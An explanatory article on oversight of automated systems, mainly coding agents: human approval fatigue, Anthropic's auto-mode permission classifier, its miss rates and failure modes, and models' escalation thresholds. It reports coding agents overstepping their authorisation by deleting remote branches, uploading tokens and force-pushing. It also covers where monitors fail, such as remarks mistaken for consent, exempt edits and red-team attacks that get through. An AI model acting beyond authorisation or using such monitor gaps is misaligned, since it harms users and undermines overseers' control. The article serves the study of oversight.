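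The NTSB report describes how Volvo simulated the Tempe crash to find out what Volvo's emergency braking would have done. Uber had switched that braking off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo started with the car's recorded position and speed, then created 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, using video of the crash to choose a range of walking speeds and crossing angles.

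In each version, the simulation calculated that Volvo's sensors would detect at a distance of 50 metres that she was on a collision course. The car would warn the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and brake 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

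Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The first assumption matters most, because Uber's system failed to recognise what its sensors had detected. A simulation that supplied the correct label would not have exposed that fault. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided a useful check by driving a real Volvo of the same model towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

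Uber used another method, replaying the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. The NTSB reports that the new version correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This tests recognition, but only on one scene, which Uber already knew about when it finished the software. The result shows that the repair worked in that scene, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would handle a different unusual scene.

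Developers can also use variations like those in Volvo's simulated test for training, by letting the driving software act in each one and penalising it for collisions and unnecessary braking. The set should include harmless look-alikes, such as a person with a bicycle waiting at the side of the road. Otherwise the software may learn to brake for everyone near the road, just as students who trained only on bags with weapons flagged too many harmless bags. Developers also need to keep some kinds of scene out of training and use them for testing, because software that scores well on new versions of a familiar crash may still do badly at a closed freeway lane.

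Simulating one car at a time would also have missed the backlog in San Francisco. To find it, a developer has to simulate a power outage across a third of the city, including the whole fleet, the remote workers and the hotline. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies run similar tests of their emergency plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where an agency requests it, on the road.

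## People approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Developers get requests to approve its commands throughout the day, whereas Waymo's remote workers got too many requests at once during the San Francisco power cut. Nearly all of the agent's commands are harmless, such as running a test, but a few can do serious damage. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has recorded cases in which its agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, or uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

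### What the user sees

A permission prompt pauses the agent so the user can approve or reject its next step. Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with a classifier that reviews actions in the user's place.

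The user typically sees the command and a few buttons. For example, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro tries to print a file of cloud credentials, the user can allow the command once, deny it once, or create a rule for future requests. Most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

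The command line a user is asked to approve may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 105 of the 290 incident reports the researchers analysed, the user's review was part of the problem. Most of these users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 cases the prompt was uninformative.

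After many routine requests, people may start approving commands without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. It resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, where nurses stop responding to alarms, except that the developer still responds by clicking "approve", which runs the command. The agent also waits for an answer, so approving is the quickest way to get back to work.

### High approval rates

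Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports that Kiro users accepted 97.1% of prompts over one week. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of the agent's actions, so users refused about one in 220 of all the actions it tried to take.

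These rates alone don't prove that users are inattentive. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. A user who refuses 3% might be refusing every dangerous command along with some harmless ones, or only harmless ones. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect better agents, different users or more fatigue.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% of commands that users refuse with the 39% of plans that they reject. Users evidently do not agree to everything the agent proposes. But they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and the commands that follow an approved plan are often steps they have already agreed to. Even attentive users would therefore probably refuse a smaller share of commands than of plans.

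Users' settings and their own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. For *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

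Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. This matters because some harm, such as a leaked password, never appears in the code, even to a developer who reads every changed line.

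Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

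### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by planting an exception. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

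The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to complete the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

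Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the classifier's catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could explain some of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

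Testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even near the start of a session, so fatigue within the session cannot be the main cause. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

That last possibility is a serious limitation. The codebase was artificial and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer responsible for a company's customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have encouraged care.

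Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in its announcement that the classifier would become the default. It did not publish the list of dangerous commands or say how often the testers and the classifier wrongly blocked routine commands in these sessions. Those error rates matter because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test. The gap between the classifier and the testers is wide enough to be convincing evidence that the classifier catches more commands of this kind, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

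### Seven months of code review

People might also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

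Over the same period, approval of changes written by people fell in the same repositories, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. More approvals with fewer comments could mean that they had stopped reviewing the agents' work closely. But the agents were updated during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality to separate the two explanations.

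A follow-up on the same reviews, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found no steady decline in how varied, specific or constructive the comments were. There is good evidence that reviewers approved more over time, but only weak evidence that they became careless.

### The threshold for a fallible reviewer

The escalation threshold c/C assumes that the reviewer catches every exception. Suppose the reviewer catches only a share r of them. Approving a case that has probability p of being an exception still costs pC on average. Escalating it costs c for the review, plus (1 − r)pC for the exceptions that the reviewer lets through. Escalation is cheaper when

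c + (1 − r)pC < pC

which simplifies to

p > c / (rC)

With r = 0.136, the threshold is about 7.4 times as high as for a perfect reviewer. If a missed exception costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the thresholds are:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.59% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.74% |
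| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 2.0% |

If missing an exception is less than 7.4 times as bad as having to do a review, it is never worthwhile to consult a reviewer who catches 13.6% of exceptions (r = 0.136), because the probability that the command is an exception (p) would have to exceed 100%.

Even above the threshold, such a reviewer helps very little. If a command has a 1% chance of being dangerous, approving it brings an average loss equivalent to 10 reviews, and escalating it brings a loss of 9.64. A perfect reviewer would reduce the loss to one review. The agent may do better to drop the command and look for a safer way to do the job, as long as the loss from the detour is less than 9.64 reviews.

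The formula leaves out the losses from refusing harmless commands, and including them would raise the threshold further. It also treats r as fixed, although people may catch fewer exceptions as prompts accumulate.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect using 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled each action as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules or a language model gave every action a risk score, and the system escalated any action whose score reached a chosen threshold.

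The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%. Turan tried three values for the number of reviews before fatigue began:

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
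|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating every action was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them. The reviewer spent attention on low-risk actions and then missed dangerous ones.

This result depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but only one in five within 40 reviews. If the decline were gentler, escalating everything might be safest. The best share to escalate would also be different in routine work, because 83 of Turan's 125 actions counted as dangerous.

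Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how good a selective system would have to be. If an agent asks about every command, a user who has already seen more than 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of blocking a dangerous one. If the agent asked only about suspicious commands, the user might keep blocking dangerous ones at the early rate of 17%. The selective agent would then be safer if it asked about at least 30% of dangerous commands (0.05/0.17), which even a crude filter might manage. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment.

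### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

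One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% in the group with the model and 40% in the group that wrote rules. After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on every action (95% interval 8 to 32). The difference between the rule-writers and the group with the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

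The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

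Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the group that decided on everything, 10.9 on average compared with 18. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Some of that gap may arise because stricter rule-writers chose "never" and so did not see those prompts. But this cannot explain why the rule-writers blocked less overall, since their total includes what the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already set limits, though Yan's experiment did not test this.

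Overreach is not always harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. No real money or data was at stake in the trial. It is good evidence that broad categories with an "ask" option can fail to protect people, but narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might work better.

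### Prompts that explain the consequences

A prompt can also give the reviewer more context. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send report.csv. The request looks fine unless the user knows that the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four approval screens:

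| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance.

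The consequence screen takes about 17 seconds longer to read than the short description and raises the catch rate from 45% to 76%. Under the threshold formula, counting only reading time and missed exceptions, it is the better choice when the expected loss from approving, pC, exceeds about 55 seconds of the reviewer's time. The short description is worth showing from about 36 seconds. The agent should therefore show the consequences in nearly every case where asking is worthwhile at all.

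The volunteers' catch rates are probably higher than people would achieve in routine work. Even with the short description, the volunteers caught more than three times the share of unsafe requests that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were different, but half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The prevalence effect would lower the testers' catch rate relative to the volunteers'.

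### Learning from past approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Their advice draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. It is relevant to developers who want to train an agent on users' past approvals or turn repeated approvals into a standing rule.

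As with the blood-cell labels, an agent trained on users' decisions would learn their mistakes. If users caught dangerous commands only as often as Anthropic's testers did, 86% of those commands would be logged as approved. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a similar feedback loop, in which poor oversight enters the training data and makes later systems worse.

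Refusals are not reliable labels either, since people may refuse a safe command because they would rather do the job another way. Planted dangerous commands make better training examples because the correct answer is known in advance. For commands from real sessions, the agent's developer could pay specialists to recheck a sample of the approvals, with enough time and context to work out what each command would have done.

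## A classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions

The classifier that now reviews Claude Code's actions by default is a language model separate from the agent. Anthropic described it in March 2026 as part of auto mode, a middle option between approving every action by hand and turning off approval prompts.

### From a vague request to a block

In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and developers usually keep some branches on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

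Auto mode first checks whether an action can skip the classifier. A fixed allowlist exempts tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text. Users can add narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because the developer can review them through version control. The command to delete branches is not exempt, so it goes to the classifier.

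The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. The agent therefore cannot argue that the user has implicitly agreed, and hostile text in a file does not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier cannot check which branches the server listed or who owns them.

The review has two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no and is told to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion on a shared server, so Anthropic says auto mode would block this command.

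The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, not to work around the block. For example, the agent could delete only local branches, or show the user a list and ask. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide. If the agent is running with no user interface, the program stops instead.

### Error rates at each stage

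Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
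| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can remove blocks but not add them. It removes about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions.

The miss rates for overeager actions are much less certain than the false-alarm rates. Nine misses in 52 actions is a rate of 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, and the two stages differ by only five or six actions. The reported 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over repeated runs, though Anthropic doesn't explain it.

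The sample may also make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same set.

Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous actions are. If they made up one in 1,000, the published rates would produce these results for every 100,000 actions:

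| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Routine actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17.2% |

Even after both stages, about five out of six blocked actions would be harmless. (The precision matches the 17% miss rate only by coincidence.)

The second stage prevents about 8,090 false blocks but adds about ten misses, or one miss for every 780 false blocks prevented. By that measure, it is worth having only if a miss is less than 780 times as bad as a false block. Someone whose agent can reach a production database might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage alone. For ordinary coding, that would be tiresome because it would block one harmless action in 12. False blocks alone would use up the session's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 with both stages.

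### Why a false block can be cheap

A false block in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once and may not require anything from the user, whereas a false alarm in a hospital takes up a nurse's time. If every false block ended the session, a false-block rate of 0.4% would stop 63% of 250-action sessions. With retries, such a session would average one false block, and the agent would probably find another way to do the job.

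Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that an engineer at the driverless-car company Nuro had earlier built a prototype that worked differently. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person on Slack. A session of 250 actions would produce about 25 messages. Precision matters more in the prototype because every false alarm takes some of the reviewer's attention.

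Retries also give a dangerous plan more chances to get through. If an agent made up to three attempts at the same harmful result, and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, 43% of such plans would succeed. The real figure should be lower, since the agent has instructions to respect the block and the classifier can read the earlier attempts, but the risk is still a good reason to limit retries.

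The number of blocks does not show how useful they are. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked just 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if the agents never tried anything dangerous. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocks to estimate how many were correct.

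### Mistaking a remark for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had approved it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent prepares a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

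This is a failure of judgement about what the rules allow, so stricter blocking is a poor remedy. It would also stop force-pushes that users had asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A version given only the agent's actions had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Adding the agent's messages and the output of its commands worsened performance on the overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the decision.

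By October, Anthropic had published more precise rules about consent. Some blocks, such as the one on leaking private data, apply whatever the user says. The user can lift others by describing the exact action in a message. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo".

Users can also forbid an action in conversation, such as by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for such limits in the conversation each time it reviews an action, so it can miss one if the software drops that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must never do.

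These rules address the right problem, but Anthropic's later test results do not include a new miss rate for real overeager actions. This makes it hard to know how much better the classifier has become at judging consent.

The agent's own behaviour also depends on how clearly the user sets limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated this, but overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when it didn't. A test that spells out the limits can therefore make an agent look much safer than it would be with ordinary, vaguer requests.

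### Tests with vague requests

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this with 128 requests, most of them deliberately vague. The requests were to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. The researchers had a list of what the user had authorised for each request. The agent worked in an isolated environment with simulated tools.

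The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authorisation. Auto mode let 115 of these through, a miss rate of 81%:

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Exempt as edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

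The exemption for edits is based on the assumption that a developer can notice and undo a bad one. In this test, some project files recorded the state of stored data and running jobs, so changing one of those files counted as changing the data or the job. Version control helps less when other people or programs use the changed file immediately.

The branch requests resembled the case in Anthropic's incident log, but the classifier missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions. It had reviewed all of these commands, so the exemption did not cause the misses. The researchers had made the permitted and forbidden targets very similar, such as branches with nearly the same name that belonged to different people. A classifier that cannot read the list of branches may have little information to tell them apart.

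Ji and colleagues point out that their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because everyday work contains far fewer such close calls. A language model also judged which actions were unsafe, though a person agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled judgments. The test dates from the spring, and Anthropic has since added rules on several of these situations, including one against deleting certain resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

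The researchers also ran the same requests with no permission checks. The agent safely completed 38 of 128 tasks without auto mode and 42 with it. Auto mode prevented some harm but also stopped some legitimate work.

### Commands that look the same

Sometimes nothing in the conversation shows that an action is dangerous. For example, a command to rebuild a project might run a script that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless script.

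Auto mode wrongly blocked only 3.9% of the look-alikes, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Both the agent and the classifier ran on non-Anthropic models in this test, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's current models.

They then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed and gives a short report to a model, which approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state. With the same models inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

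In the researchers' own test program, the approving model without a report blocked 61.8% of the look-alikes, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the look-alikes, and harm fell to 7.8%. The report improved both error rates by giving the model information about what the command had done. Changing the threshold could not have achieved this, because a stricter threshold would reduce harm only by blocking more actions of every kind.

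Caper cannot take back anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as a message to another server, so it has to cut off the network during a trial run. The researchers designed the paired tasks themselves, and these tasks are unusually favourable to a system that observes a command's effects, so the smaller improvement on the broader set is probably a better guide to Caper's general value.

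### Hardening against synthetic attacks

Anthropic now also gives its classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier receives information on whether that repository is public.

Some of these changes came from a two-week test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

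The results on unseen attacks are the stronger evidence, because a developer can fix known examples without improving the classifier in general. But Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate with them, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

### Why the miss rates differ

Published miss rates for auto mode now range from under 6% to 70%, even without counting the actions that skip the classifier:

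| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks, after hardening | Not stated | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Mostly vague requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% |

The 11% comes from the experiment in which paid testers each saw one planted command. Its difference from the 17% may be due to chance, since 11% is within the interval for the 52 overeager actions, near the lower end. The experiment also used a classifier that was several months newer.

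If the difference is real, it could be because the classifier sometimes mistakes a user's request for consent to an action the user didn't authorize. An overeager action usually begins with something the user did ask for. The experimenters chose the planted commands because they were clearly dangerous, and the testers had presumably said nothing that the classifier could take as a request for them. The miss rate is highest in the test where permitted and forbidden actions are most alike, which fits this explanation, but the tests differ in many other ways.

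The 17% miss rate is probably more relevant to everyday use, despite the small sample, because it comes from mistakes agents made in real work. By either figure, the classifier is a much better reviewer than the testers. Under the formula c/(rC), a classifier that misses 17% has an escalation threshold 1.2 times that of a perfect reviewer, compared with 7.4 times for the testers. With a miss rate of 70%, the threshold would be about 3.4 times as high as a perfect reviewer's.

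Besides the testers, auto mode can be compared with someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such a person, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Miss rates do not measure how much harm users suffer. For evidence of that harm, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The share was also higher with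 manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users choose which mode to work in, and their choices could produce much of this gap. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can do serious damage. Those sessions could then contain more harm even if manual approval were safer for any given task.

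Another problem is that Anthropic selected only flagged sessions, so the percentages are shares of those and not of all sessions. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 63 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, the share with harm is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, it is 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The systems could flag more auto-mode sessions if they often flag attempts that the classifier then blocks.

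Other differences could favour manual approval. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If auto-mode sessions also contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, so auto mode would look better in a comparison per action than in one per session.

Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or what share of each mode's sessions it flagged, and it used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The result is encouraging and consistent with the experiment on planted commands, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the lower rate of harm. A stronger test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes, then count harm in a random sample of all sessions, including those that no safety system had flagged.

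## Language models deciding whether to act or escalate

A permission classifier reviews an action only after the agent has proposed it. The agent could also decide to ask a person for approval first. It often has more information than the classifier, because it has read the files and the output of its own commands. To decide well, it needs a good estimate of its chance of being wrong and a threshold for asking that weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of interrupting someone.

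### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when a model works alone. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. But waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, so Claude should also look for ways to shorten the delay, such as making choices that are easy to undo and continuing with other work in the meantime.

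OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) asked for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one of its examples, a model misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar request to clean up old branches.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of its examples, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. When an action is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

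*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two other provisions that affect escalation. Under the first, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Without such a rule, an agent that suspected a test might approve a dangerous command because it expected no harm, as some of Anthropic's paid testers may have done. OpenAI also moved the section on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it changes little in practice.

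The rule about bank details specifies its trigger, so an agent only has to notice the change, but most actions have no such trigger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. For an agent, this includes judging how likely a mistake has to be before it is worth pausing to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so their actual thresholds have to be measured.

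### Inferring a model's threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models had to predict real people's recorded decisions in five tasks: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would rate higher, and whom a person would choose to save in a driverless-car dilemma.

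Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction, with one sentence of reasoning. It usually received an accuracy signal too, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

The researchers used the signal to vary how reliable a prediction appeared and observe when the model stopped escalating. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the escalation rate against accuracy. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate.

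Under the rule from the first section, an agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/C. An implicit threshold therefore corresponds to a ratio between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. The last column here comes from that formula:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
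| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | – |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if all of them were right. The threshold does not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalates less readily. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini for a more capable agent could therefore get one that also escalates much less often.

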